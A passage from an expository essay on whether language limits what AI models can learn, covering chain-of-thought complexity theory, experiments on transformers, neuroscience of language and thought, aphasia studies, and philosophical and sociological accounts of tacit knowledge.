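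Computer scientists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input, provided the number of operations grows no faster than some power of the input's length. NC¹, which includes the cup game, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the length. Most experts believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, but nobody has proved it.

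William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had earlier shown that a transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately can only solve problems in TC⁰. Feng and colleagues apply this result to arithmetic expressions with brackets. They replace every number with its remainder after division by a fixed prime, so that each number fits in one token.

- Suppose TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Then for any fixed number of layers, and any limit on the width of the vectors that grows as a power of the input's length, there is a length at which no transformer within those limits can answer every expression correctly straight away.
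- For any maximum length, some transformer with five layers, five attention heads in each layer and vectors of a fixed width can write out a correct solution step by step.

If numbers are replaced by their remainders after division by 7, for example, the model would turn (2 + 3) × 4 into 5 × 4 and then into 6. At each step, the perceptrons look up the result of one operation, and attention copies the rest of the expression. Feng and colleagues prove the same pair of results for systems of linear equations, with four layers instead of five. They describe the gain as an increase in effective depth, which grows in proportion to the length of the written solution.

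Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, ask how many steps a transformer needs. Write CoT(t) for the yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve if it writes t(n) tokens before answering an input of length n. Then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

A transformer that writes t tokens can solve any problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in t steps. Any problem that a transformer can solve with t tokens needs at most roughly t + log n memory, where n is the length of the input. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can track any system with a fixed set of states, such as the cups. If it can grow as any power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the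 problems in the class P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some power of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of tokens is unlimited.

The proof shows how a line of tokens can act as a memory. A Turing machine reads and rewrites symbols on a tape, but a transformer simulating one cannot change a token it has already written. So at each step the transformer writes down only what the simulated machine changed. To read a place on the tape, it uses attention to look up the latest change made there.

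These results depend on idealisations. Both papers assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. To show what written steps make possible, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume attention that spreads its weight equally over a chosen set of tokens, and a slightly unusual way of rescaling vectors between layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) finds, without assuming growing precision, that a transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T operations can.

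Other details of the idealisation matter more, because whether a problem needs a chain of thought depends partly on the mathematical model of attention chosen. For example, a TC⁰ circuit can solve the parity problem, which is to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, with no written steps. But *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that if each attention head can attend to only one earlier token, the number of written steps must grow in proportion to the string's length.

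### From the theorems to real models

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the theory on a version of the cup game with 60 possible arrangements. Small transformers that wrote down every intermediate arrangement solved it perfectly for sequences of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is about chance. Models trained to answer without writing anything could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The limit is therefore real, but it rises quickly as layers are added. The theorems guarantee that some length is too long for a model with a hundred layers, but they do not establish what that length is.

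The results for larger models are harder to interpret. He and colleagues posed the same problem to Alibaba's Qwen3 models as a puzzle about rotating an object. Without a chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations. The theorems can't explain this, because a two-layer transformer can learn to follow four moves. The models did equally badly on a version that amounts to adding up moves around a clock, which a single pass could in principle handle. Apparently they had never learned to solve these problems in a single pass, even when that was possible.

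They had not fully learned to use written steps either. With its full chain of thought, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, got 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight, and no model got more than 7.5% right on longer sequences. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable weights exist, but warn that training may not find them. The small models that Feng and colleagues trained did almost perfectly, but they learned from a million examples per task with every step written out.

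Erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B and three smaller models based on DeepSeek-R1 by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Nobody knows how well a transformer could do on these problems in one pass, so the drop shows only how much these particular models rely on their written steps. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain. The models needed order to work out the answer, but once a sentence stated the answer, they could find it almost anywhere in the chain.

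None of the theorems requires the written steps to be in a human language, or even readable. In Feng and colleagues' general theorem about methods that fill in grids, the model's top-layer output vector is rounded to the nearest permitted value and fed straight back in as the next input, without being turned into words. Work by He and colleagues shows that a fixed number of such vector steps cannot replace a chain of thought on the hardest serial problems, but a fixed number of words couldn't either. The extra power comes from feeding results back through the layers as many times as the problem requires, which a model could do with a sequence that nobody can read.

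## Is language for communication or for thought?

Part of the argument's first premise is that the needs of communication have shaped language, and its fourth premise is that a language model reasons in language. Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about both ideas as they apply to people. Some now believe brain research shows that people think by other means and use language to share their thoughts. If so, it might seem that a machine trained on language learns how people talk without learning how they think.

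### Four claims about language and thought

The idea that language is for thinking comes in several strengths. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, sort its versions in a review for the journal Nature. From strongest to weakest, the main positions in the debate are:

- Language is necessary for all thought, or at least for thoughts that can be true or false. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Michael Dummett held views of this kind.
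- Language is necessary for some kinds of thought. The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed that people need it to combine information from different domains, such as the colour of a wall and the shape of a room.
- Language helps people think, by making some tasks faster or more accurate, but they could manage without it.
- Language only carries thoughts from one person to another.

A child might need language to develop an ability that an adult can use without it. Fedorenko and colleagues reject both necessity claims for adults and doubt them for children. They also accept that words and other symbols can make some tasks easier. Lupyan and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the Fedorenko group's position by describing it as the view that language is strictly for communication.

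The American philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word "language" more broadly in *The Language of Thought* (1975), where he argued that people think in an inner system of symbols, also called Mentalese. Like English, it has basic symbols and rules for combining them, so anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. But it isn't English or any other language that people speak. One of his arguments was that a child learning the word "dog" has to guess what it means, and she can only make that guess in a medium she already has.

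In their Nature review, Fedorenko and colleagues leave open whether thinking relies on symbols, on patterns of activity like those in artificial neural networks, or on both. Someone who agrees with Fodor can therefore accept everything in the review and still hold that thoughts are a kind of sentence.

### Finding the language areas

To test whether thinking uses the brain's language areas, researchers first have to locate them in each person, because their exact position varies and areas with quite different functions lie right next to them. Fedorenko and her colleagues do this with a method called a localizer. A person reads sentences and lists of made-up words in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences make up that person's language network. The researchers then measure activity in those areas while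 the person does other tasks.

The brain's language network is active when people understand or produce language, whether spoken, written or signed. It responds most to sentences, less to unconnected words and least to made-up words, which suggests that it handles grammar as well as word meanings. Fedorenko and colleagues report that it is largely inactive during arithmetic, formal logic, demanding memory tasks and thinking about what other people believe. If people reasoned in English, it should be active during these tasks.

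The brain's language network shows little activity when people read computer code, although a program is a string of symbols with a strict grammar. Code, arithmetic and logic rely instead on the "multiple demand" network, which responds to many kinds of difficult tasks.

There are exceptions. In a 2021 study that the review cites, Anna Ivanova and colleagues asked people to judge whether drawings of simple events were plausible. The language network responded, though less than it did to sentences about the same events. A scan can't show whether people needed this activity to judge the drawings or were only describing them to themselves. Researchers can find out by testing people who have lost the use of the language network.

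### Reasoning with severe aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. Ivanova's team gave the picture task to two people with global aphasia, the most severe form. Both did badly at matching sentences to pictures, but they judged the plausibility of the pictures nearly as well as healthy people their age. So the language network may be active during this task without being necessary for it.

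Other studies use similarly small numbers of patients. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain and severe problems with grammar. All three could still do basic arithmetic and solve problems with brackets, where the answer depends on how the parts are grouped. A 2007 study by some of the same researchers found that a man with severe aphasia could do algebra. Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier found that a man with very little grammar could reason about cause and effect and about other people's false beliefs.

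The evidence about planning includes a 1980 report on a man who lost his language for hours at a time during epileptic attacks. During one attack, he got off a train at the right town, found a hotel and ordered a meal by pointing at a menu he could not read.

One clear case of a person without language doing a kind of thinking would refute the claim that such thinking strictly requires language. But a single case doesn't show what usually happens. Lupyan and colleagues cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on nonverbal reasoning, or had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Fedorenko and colleagues expect some people with aphasia to have trouble reasoning, because the language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, and an injury can damage both.

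Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues tested this explanation in 2018 with 80 patients. They estimated how much of each patient's injury fell within the language network and how much within the multiple demand network. Damage to the multiple demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Damage to the language network predicted less fluency with words, but not worse problem-solving.

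People can also keep their language abilities when their reasoning is impaired. Fedorenko and colleagues cite schizophrenia and Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that often causes intellectual disability. They also cite Down syndrome, a weaker example because many people with it have lasting difficulties with grammar. These cases show that language is not enough for good reasoning, but it could still be useful or even essential.

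### An efficient code

Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages look like efficient codes for sending messages. Common words tend to be short, and words that belong together tend to be close together. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between linked words add up to 13 in English word order and 15 in Japanese word order. They add up to 20 and 22 in two orders that languages rarely use. In a study of 37 languages, linked words were closer together than they would be in a random order.

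Some of this evidence fits other uses of language equally well. Keeping linked words close together saves memory, and would do so even for someone talking silently to herself. The philosopher Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that the compactness of language helps with inference as well as communication, so languages may have adapted partly to thinking.

Noam Chomsky has argued that language is more ambiguous than we would expect of a system designed for communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what listeners already know. They add that thoughts do not seem ambiguous. Someone who says to herself "I must go to the bank" knows whether she means the river or the building, so her thought must contain something that the words leave out.

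In *Origins of Human Communication* (2008), the psychologist Michael Tomasello traces language to cooperation. People point things out to help each other, and pointing is informative only because both people know what they are doing together. On his account, such gestures came first and spoken language built on them.

The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar links language to the size of human groups. Monkeys and apes maintain their friendships by grooming each other, one partner at a time. In *Grooming, Gossip, and the Evolution of Language* (1996), Dunbar used the relation between brain size and group size in primates to estimate that people naturally live in groups of about 150. Grooming that many companions would take around 40% of the day, about twice as much as any other primate spends. Talking takes less time because a speaker can address several people at once. Patrik Lindenfors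 and colleagues repeated the estimate in 2021 and found a margin of error too wide to support any particular number, but the idea that talk replaced some grooming doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Neither theory implies that language can convey only social matters. A trait may evolve for one purpose and later serve another, which is one reason Fedorenko and colleagues make no strong claims about how language began.

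The more important consequence for language models is that speakers leave out what their listeners can supply. People rarely write that a dropped cup falls down rather than up, because their readers already know it. A text-only model has to work it out from sentences about broken china and wet floors. The needs of communication therefore give some support to the argument's second premise.

### Watumull's defence of language as thought

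*Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, by the linguist Watumull (2024), defends the Chomskyan view against the *Nature* review. Watumull complains that the review never defines "language", "thought" or "communication". He uses "language" to mean an internal procedure that combines elements into larger structures without limit. He thinks people use it mainly to create thoughts and only sometimes to share them.

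Watumull's objection to the experiments relies on Chomsky's distinction between competence, a person's knowledge of her language, and performance, her use of it. Some people with normal language cannot read, so a reading test measures one use of language and not the underlying knowledge. Watumull says the same is true of the studies in the review.

But the comparison with reading is not close. Someone who can't read can still talk, which shows that she knows her language. The researchers who tested people with severe aphasia checked both their speech and their understanding, and confirmed that the problem lay in words and grammar, not in hearing or moving the mouth. If these patients still have full competence, it doesn't show in how they use words.

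Watumull could answer that people who can solve equations still have language, even if they can't understand a sentence. He describes language as a general system, "effectively a 'language of thought'", that builds structures from words, musical notes or numbers. This definition protects the claim that thought requires language, but only by making "language" mean something close to Fodor's Mentalese. The claim then no longer implies that people reason in English, so it gives no reason to think that a machine trained on English can represent only what English expresses.

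### What language leaves behind

Most people with aphasia used language for decades before they lost it. They may still rely on concepts they learned through words, so their abilities show little about whether a child needs language to develop thought.

Deaf children whose hearing parents don't know a sign language provide better evidence, because they may spend years with almost no language. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that these children can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of causes, though some abilities develop late. They add that language and reasoning already use separate brain networks in young children. Lupyan and colleagues cite studies in which deaf children with little early language had difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's minds. These findings are compatible, because language could be unnecessary for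 an ability and still make it much easier to acquire.

Adults with aphasia, by contrast, have no pronounced difficulty understanding other people's minds. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language matters mainly while this ability is developing, since people usually learn what others think by being told.

Numbers may work in a similar way. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who communicated with gestures of their own and had no conventional language. The four adults had jobs and used money, but when they had to match a set of more than three objects, they often produced only roughly the right number. Varley's three patients, who had learned to count before their injuries, could calculate exactly. Perhaps people need number words to learn exact numbers but not to keep using them. However, people who grow up without a conventional language usually miss much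 of school as well, which could also explain some of the difference.

Fedorenko and colleagues note that the numeral "9" represents an exact number without being a word of any natural language. Lupyan and colleagues focus more on where such symbols come from. Almost any child can learn a system of numbers, though very few people could invent one. Lupyan's group sees number words as being among the thousands of ready-made abstractions that a vocabulary holds in compressed form.

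Experiments also suggest that words affect how people learn and perceive. With everything else held constant, people learn categories more easily when the categories have names. They have more trouble learning rules while doing a separate verbal task. Hearing a word can even help them see an object they would otherwise miss.

None of this shows that people think in words, as Lupyan and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the brain becomes specialised for grammar and speech sounds through practice, while other abilities still depend on what people have learned through language. So they can accept most of the brain-imaging results and still disagree with Fedorenko about how much language changes the mind.

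### How often people think in words

Many people are sure that they think in words because they hear themselves doing it. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has tested such impressions by giving people a beeper that sounds at random times and asking what they were experiencing just before the beep. In a 2008 study, he and Christopher Heavey collected samples from 30 students. Inner speech appeared in about 26% of the samples. Some students reported none, while one reported it in about 75% of samples. In about 22% of all the samples, the students reported a definite thought without words or images.

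Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) asked whether differences in inner speech affect what people can do. From a pool of 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire, they tested 46 who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot. In one task, people saw five words and then typed them in order. When the words were unrelated, those with more inner speech got an average of 4.19 right, compared with 3.69 for the others. People with less inner speech also found it harder to judge whether the names of two pictured objects, such as a bone and a cone, rhymed.

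On two other tasks, inner speech made no detectable difference. One required people to alternate between adding and subtracting 3, sometimes with nothing to remind them which came next. The other tested whether they were slower to tell apart two silhouettes of the same kind of animal than silhouettes of a cat and a dog. Inner speech seems to help most when the task is about words. But the samples were large enough to detect only medium or large effects. The researchers, quoted in The Psychologist, also suggest that people with little inner speech often get by with other strategies.

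Watumull objects that people could have an inner voice without hearing it. He gives the example of the philosopher Karl Popper, who corrected his manuscripts heavily and wondered whether Bertrand Russell, whose pages were nearly clean, made the same kind of corrections quickly and unconsciously. That is possible, but unconscious sentences should still leave some trace in the brain. In Mount Royal University's *Do we all have a 'little voice' in our head?*, the psychologist Alain Morin says that inner speech reliably activates part of the left frontal lobe. If people worked out sums in silent English, consciously or not, the language network should respond, but it mostly doesn't.

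### From brains to language models

In a 2025 essay for The Verge, Benjamin Riley used this research to criticize the AI industry. Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* quotes his central claim that human thinking is "largely independent of human language". He therefore sees little reason to expect that language models will match human intelligence as they improve. He adds that a person who loses language can still think, whereas a language model without language would have nothing left.

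Comparing a person who has lost language with a model that never had it is unfair. The person learned from language and everything else for years before losing language, while the model has never learned anything. The closer human equivalent would be a brain that had never received any input. People do have sources of knowledge that a text-only model lacks, but this difference concerns what the model learns from rather than how it thinks.

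Language can be a medium of thought, a record of thought or a source of knowledge. Suppose a mathematician discovers a proof by picturing curves and writes it down in a paper, and a student learns it from the paper. Her medium was pictures rather than language, but the paper is a record of what she found and the student's source. Brain scans and aphasia studies provide evidence about the medium people think in, but they don't show how much of a person's thinking a reader can recover from their writing.

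The Nature review does not support Riley at all on language as a source of knowledge. Fedorenko and colleagues call language a critical source of information about the world and doubt that humans could have succeeded as a species without the knowledge it passes on. In *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley on a personal blog, rollofthedice2 makes the related point that language can carry the structure of what it describes even if the brain handles language and reasoning separately.

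A better argument for Riley's conclusion is that a model might learn to imitate finished proofs without learning to reason. A student who reads a proof can already reason, so the proof only has to guide them and may leave out most of what the mathematician did to find it. A model starts without that ability. The patients who speak well but reason badly show that fluent language is poor evidence of thought.

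So the evidence has to come from harder tests than conversation. Rothschild imagines a fluent but stupid system that, when asked why American states have different birds as mascots, replies that birds build nests in many states. Current models do far better on questions they have not seen before. Training on text might also teach a model to reason. To predict the last number in a worked sum, the model has to get the sum right, and it cannot memorise every possible sum. Training therefore rewards any computation that produces the answer, whether or not the text describes it. But training can still fail to find such a computation, as the cup-game experiments showed.

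The way the brain divides its work doesn't determine what a language model can learn from text. People read code mostly outside the brain's language network, yet language models trained on text write many programs that work. A transformer starts training without separate networks for language and reasoning, and the same layers process prose, code and arithmetic.

Specialised parts may still develop during training. Researchers have found circuits for noun-verb agreement in models. Kyle Mahowald, Fedorenko and others distinguish a model's ability to produce fluent language (formal competence) from its ability to use language for other tasks (functional competence). Lupyan and colleagues agree that the two probably rely on different mechanisms, but they doubt that models' performance supports this division. They point out that a model that can diagnose patients still gets that ability from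 language.

Rothschild goes further and argues that language is a medium of thought for AI. He observes that only AI systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects. Systems without this training can play Go or recognise faces, but they have not learned to reason about causes, people and numbers together. He thinks this is because language makes inference manageable by leaving out irrelevant detail. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million, most of which encode details such as the look of the street. Text is also much easier to predict than video, because there are far fewer possible next words than next frames.

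This is strong evidence that language is a good source to learn from, but weaker evidence that models think in language, because a model could learn from compact sentences and then compute with vectors that are nothing like sentences. Chain of thought supports Rothschild more directly, because the model uses words to get from one step to the next. Lupyan and colleagues compare it to inner speech and note that it improves performance on many tasks, though not all.

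Rothschild also says that some systems would prove him wrong, for example one with no training in language that could continue videos in ways that require understanding causes, people and numbers, or one that could learn new video games as quickly as people do. In a note added in May 2026, he wrote that newer AI systems, including ones trained to predict video, had not changed his basic argument. Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, using nonverbal versions of the same tasks. They expect the networks without language to match the intelligence of other animals but to struggle with analogies and understanding other minds.

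## Tacit knowledge: knowing more than one can tell

A good deal of what people know shows only in what they do. A mechanic may hear that a bearing is worn without being able to say what gives it away. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge, and it is probably the most popular evidence that language leaves something out. A model can still learn some of it, even though people seem unable to write down what they can't say, because some of the things that stop people from telling what they know don't stop a model from learning it.

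### Polanyi's faces and bicycles

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, who summarised it as "we can know more than we can tell". In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he pointed out that we can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually can't say how. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his discussion of the police Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness puts together a likeness. She can communicate the face this way only because she can match each drawing against her memory, and she can't explain how she does that.

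Polanyi thought tacit knowledge had to do with attention. A person driving in a nail attends to the nail and relies on the feeling of the hammer in her palm without attending to it. A pianist who starts to attend to his fingers falters. This shows that it is hard to perform a skill and analyse it at the same time, but a teacher could still describe the fingering afterwards.

Polanyi's bicycle example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), works differently. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve brings her upright again. The radius of the curve that just balances a lean of angle θ at speed v is

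r = v² / (g × tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres at 5 metres per second but only about 7 metres at half that speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't help them, because nobody can measure the angle and do the sum before falling over.

Nobody can say how the witness recognizes the face. A physicist can explain how riding a bicycle works, but the explanation doesn't help the rider. Only the face example suggests that the knowledge itself might be missing from everything people write.

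### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had already distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked the idea that acting intelligently means thinking of a rule and then following it. On that view, a chef would have to recite his recipes to himself before he could cook. Ryle argued that the idea leads to an infinite regress:

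1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a suitable rule.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. Someone might choose a rule that doesn't fit the situation.
3. To consider the rule intelligently, she would first have to consider another rule, about which rules fit which situations.
4. The same is true of that rule, so she could never begin.

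Ryle concluded that knowing how is an ability and does not consist of knowing facts.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagreed in *Knowing How* (2001), starting from grammar. Knowing where to find a newspaper means knowing, of some place, that one can find a newspaper there. They argued that knowing how to ride a bicycle likewise means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way to ride a bicycle. They rejected the first step of the regress, because people act on facts they know without considering them first. Someone who knows that a door opens when she turns the handle simply turns it. They also separated knowing how to do something from being able to do it, since a pianist who has lost her arms may still know how to play.

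The obvious difficulty is that someone who watches a cyclist can know that what the cyclist is doing is a way to ride a bicycle and still not know how to ride one. Stanley and Williamson answered that the cyclist knows the same fact in a different way, under what they called a practical mode of presentation. Critics reply that this mode of presentation is just another name for the ability Ryle described.

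The dispute matters less for language models than one might expect. If Stanley and Williamson are right, what a cyclist knows is a fact, but she may be able to express it only by saying "like this" and demonstrating. Those words, like McDowell's "that shade", are precise for someone who is watching but tell a reader almost nothing. If Ryle is right, no system can run on stated rules alone, because something has to apply the rules without further instructions. That is as true of people as of machines, so it gives no reason to think that only people can have know-how.

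### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the British sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it from becoming explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge stays tacit because of how people deal with each other. They keep secrets, don't realise what a listener lacks, or don't notice that something matters. In the early 1970s, Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that nobody succeeded using written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. The length of one electrical lead mattered, for example, and the first builders had kept it short without realising its importance. People could write all of this down once somebody noticed it, but a model that reads only the published papers is in the same position as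 the laboratories that failed.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, and Collins's main example is again the bicycle. He argued that the only reason we can't balance by following the rule is that our brains are too slow. If gravity were weak enough for a bicycle to fall over slowly, we could ride by reading instructions. He therefore thought that machines could reproduce this kind of knowledge. Text can state the rule for balancing, and could even record a ride as a list of angles and forces. It can't give the reader the ability to ride, but a text-only model doesn't need to ride, and it can use the rule to answer a question about balance.

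Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. A cyclist in traffic needs balance, but also has to know when a driver will give way, which varies from city to city and changes over time. People pick this up by living among others who know it. According to Chuma and colleagues, Collins did not expect anyone to make this knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future. Text contains a lot of evidence about it, because people write novels about manners and complain online about other drivers. Whether that is enough for an AI system to learn it depends on how much of a practice can be learned from talk.

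### Learning a practice from talk

Collins himself has argued that talk can be enough for a certain kind of understanding. In the mid-1990s, he began studying physicists trying to detect gravitational waves (ripples in space-time). After a few years, he found that he could join their technical conversations although he wasn't a physicist. In 2000, he argued with Barry Barish, who directed the LIGO detector project, about whether noise measurements on a 40-metre prototype justified building detectors 4 kilometres long. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) use the term "interactional expertise" for this ability to talk like an expert in a field without being able to do the work.

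Collins and Evans accept that a community needs both talk and practice to develop its language. Lions that could speak would have no word for a chair as we understand it, because they don't sit as we do. But a talking lion cub that grew up among people could learn about chairs from conversation. Collins and Evans conjecture that, in principle, someone with only interactional expertise could do as well as a practitioner on any test of language alone.

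Collins and Evans's original evidence was a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, whom he called Madeleine. She had been almost completely disabled from birth but, by his account, spoke fluently. In 2007, Collins and Evans began testing whether blind people could answer questions as sighted people do. They expected to find a limit and were surprised to find none. They acknowledge that Sacks was writing for another purpose and that their conjecture is very hard to test. They also now think it needs changing for some conditions that affect early brain development.

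If the conjecture is even roughly right, it weakens the argument that words limit a model. A person could understand a practice without taking part in it, if understanding is judged by what she says. A text-only model would not need hands or a laboratory to understand physics in this sense.

Collins does not draw that conclusion. He agreed with critics of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that a person can learn a language without a typical human body, but still held that computers could not be intelligent because they could not join a society. Collins and Evans use "language" to mean taking part in conversation, which itself relies on a lot of tacit knowledge. They also suggest that a person's command of a field's language decays without regular contact with people who work in the field. A language model's training text stops at a certain date and is mostly writing rather than speech.

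This could matter a great deal at the frontier of a science. As Chuma and colleagues report, Collins and Simon Thorne argued in 2026 that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through conversations in small, closed groups, which language models can't currently reach. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) tested models on gravitational waves. ChatGPT's answers agreed with specialists', while a model based on ten papers from viXra, an archive that hosts a good deal of fringe science, gave fringe answers. On whether the waves exist, experts gave ChatGPT's answer 7 and 9 out of ten and the fringe model's 1 and 0. The written record therefore contains the physicists' view of this question, but the question is settled, so the test provides little evidence about recent claims that physicists are still discussing among themselves.

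### Why Dreyfus's argument does not transfer

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that the AI of his day would fail because skill depends on know-how that nobody can write down as rules. He and his brother Stuart later described how learner drivers change gear at the speed an instructor has given them, while experienced drivers go by the sound and feel of the car.

The argument was strong against the programs of that time. Programmers wrote the rules and facts that made up those programs, so they couldn't program a skill that nobody could put into words. Neural networks don't depend on anyone stating the rules. Developers can train a network to recognise faces by giving it photographs labelled with names, even if they know no more about how to recognise a face than Polanyi's witness did.

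Dreyfus denied that anyone could write down rules for the skill. A defender of Dreyfus might say that the network still follows rules, because a computer runs it as exact arithmetic, but these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and they are the same whether the network recognises faces or translates Finnish.

Part of his argument survives. In the introduction to a 1992 edition of the book, he accepted that networks avoid the problem of rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs. Networks do sometimes generalise in surprising ways. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses but was relying on a watermark on the horse photographs in its training data.

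Networks also need examples of the skill itself. Text is full of examples of skills that people exercise in words, such as telling a joke or calming an angry customer. It also describes cycling, but it contains almost no examples of the skill. A text-only model is therefore most likely to miss tacit knowledge that people exercise outside language and rarely record in numbers or other symbols.

### "Tacit" in another sense

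Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, but in a sense that comes from the philosopher Martin Davies. In this sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nothing inside it states the rule but a single internal structure is responsible for all the behaviour that the rule describes. This falls between explicit knowledge, such as that of a program whose database contains "Paris is the capital of France", and behaviour that merely fits a rule, which doesn't reveal what happens inside the system.

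Suppose a model answers "Paris" to ten different questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. It might have memorised ten separate answers, or one internal structure might produce all of them. The answers alone can't show which is true, but changing the model's internals can. If one structure produces all ten answers, a single change to it should alter them all without affecting the model's answer about where the Brandenburg Gate is.

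Kevin Meng and colleagues did this kind of experiment in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. To find where the model stored a fact, they disrupted its activations until it gave a wrong answer, then restored them piece by piece until the right answer returned. This pointed to the perceptrons in the middle layers. They then changed the weights there so that, for example, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model also gave the new location when answering paraphrased questions, and it mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Most of its unrelated answers stayed the same.

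Davies thought neural networks couldn't meet his conditions. He required all inputs with the same meaning to share some identical feature that triggers the same process, but a network represents a word slightly differently in each context. Budding relaxes this condition and argues that similar inputs need only have similar vectors. She calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always generalise, and a later study found that editing other layers worked about as well, so the method may not locate a fact reliably.

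Davies's sense of "tacit" is almost independent of Polanyi's. GPT-J can state where the Eiffel Tower is, so that fact isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense. Polanyi's sense fits cases where a model can do something but can't report how, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribes its own method of addition. Budding's argument supports the reply to Dreyfus by showing that a network can hold structured knowledge without stored rules, though it doesn't show that a model has learned what people know but can't put into words.

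### Passing a concept from one model to another

In Spangher and colleagues' experiments on passing concepts between models, one model (the transmitter) labels texts according to an instruction, and another (the receiver) has to work out the instruction from 30 labelled texts. The transmitter then labels new texts under both the original instruction and the reconstructed one.

The score is the information the two sets of labels share, at most 1 bit per text. Comparing labels is safer than comparing the two instructions, because a receiver might write an instruction that sounds right but doesn't work.

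To see how concepts fare as models improve, they used 14 models from five families, with between 1.2 and 73 billion weights. They gave each model a capability score, z, based on 240 judgements that a program can check. They then examined 1,270 criteria for judging texts such as jokes, short stories, peer reviews and news homepages. For each criterion, they fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the 14 results:

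y = L / (1 + e^(−k(z − z₀)))

L is the level at which the curve flattens, k is the curve's steepness and z₀ is its midpoint. They compared L with the models' results on simple rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark. For 321 criteria, the curve flattened at about that level or higher, so models can apparently transmit them already. For 884, the results were still rising with capability. For the remaining 65, the curve flattened below that level.

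Of these 65 criteria, 41 concern humour, 13 news homepages, 9 peer review and 2 creative writing. Criteria about identity and social groups, such as fidelity to a comic persona or to Australian humour conventions, make up 23% of the 65 but only 6% of the other criteria. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. That is plausible, but more than three quarters of the 65 don't concern identity or social groups.

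They also tested whether models could convey with examples what they couldn't put into a definition. For 449 criteria, they added four examples to the definition, two that fit the criterion and two that didn't. Averaged over two models, the examples raised the score by about 0.006 bits, from only about 0.04 bits with the definition alone. If half the labels were yes and errors were equally likely in both directions, 0.04 bits would mean that the two sets of labels agreed on about 62% of texts, compared with 50% for guessing. The examples would raise agreement to about 63%.

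The test might have been unfair to examples, because they may show something that a rule can't express, which would be lost when the receiver writes its rule. Spangher and colleagues therefore let the receiver pass on labelled texts instead, and the scores were slightly lower.

### How firm is the limit?

The division into 321, 884 and 65 criteria is based on y, not on the reconstruction test. According to an appendix, y measures how closely a model's labels agree with those of the other models when all of them have the same definition, adjusted for how consistent the model's labels are. This is evidence of how similarly models understand a definition, which is related to whether they could reconstruct it from labelled texts, but not the same.

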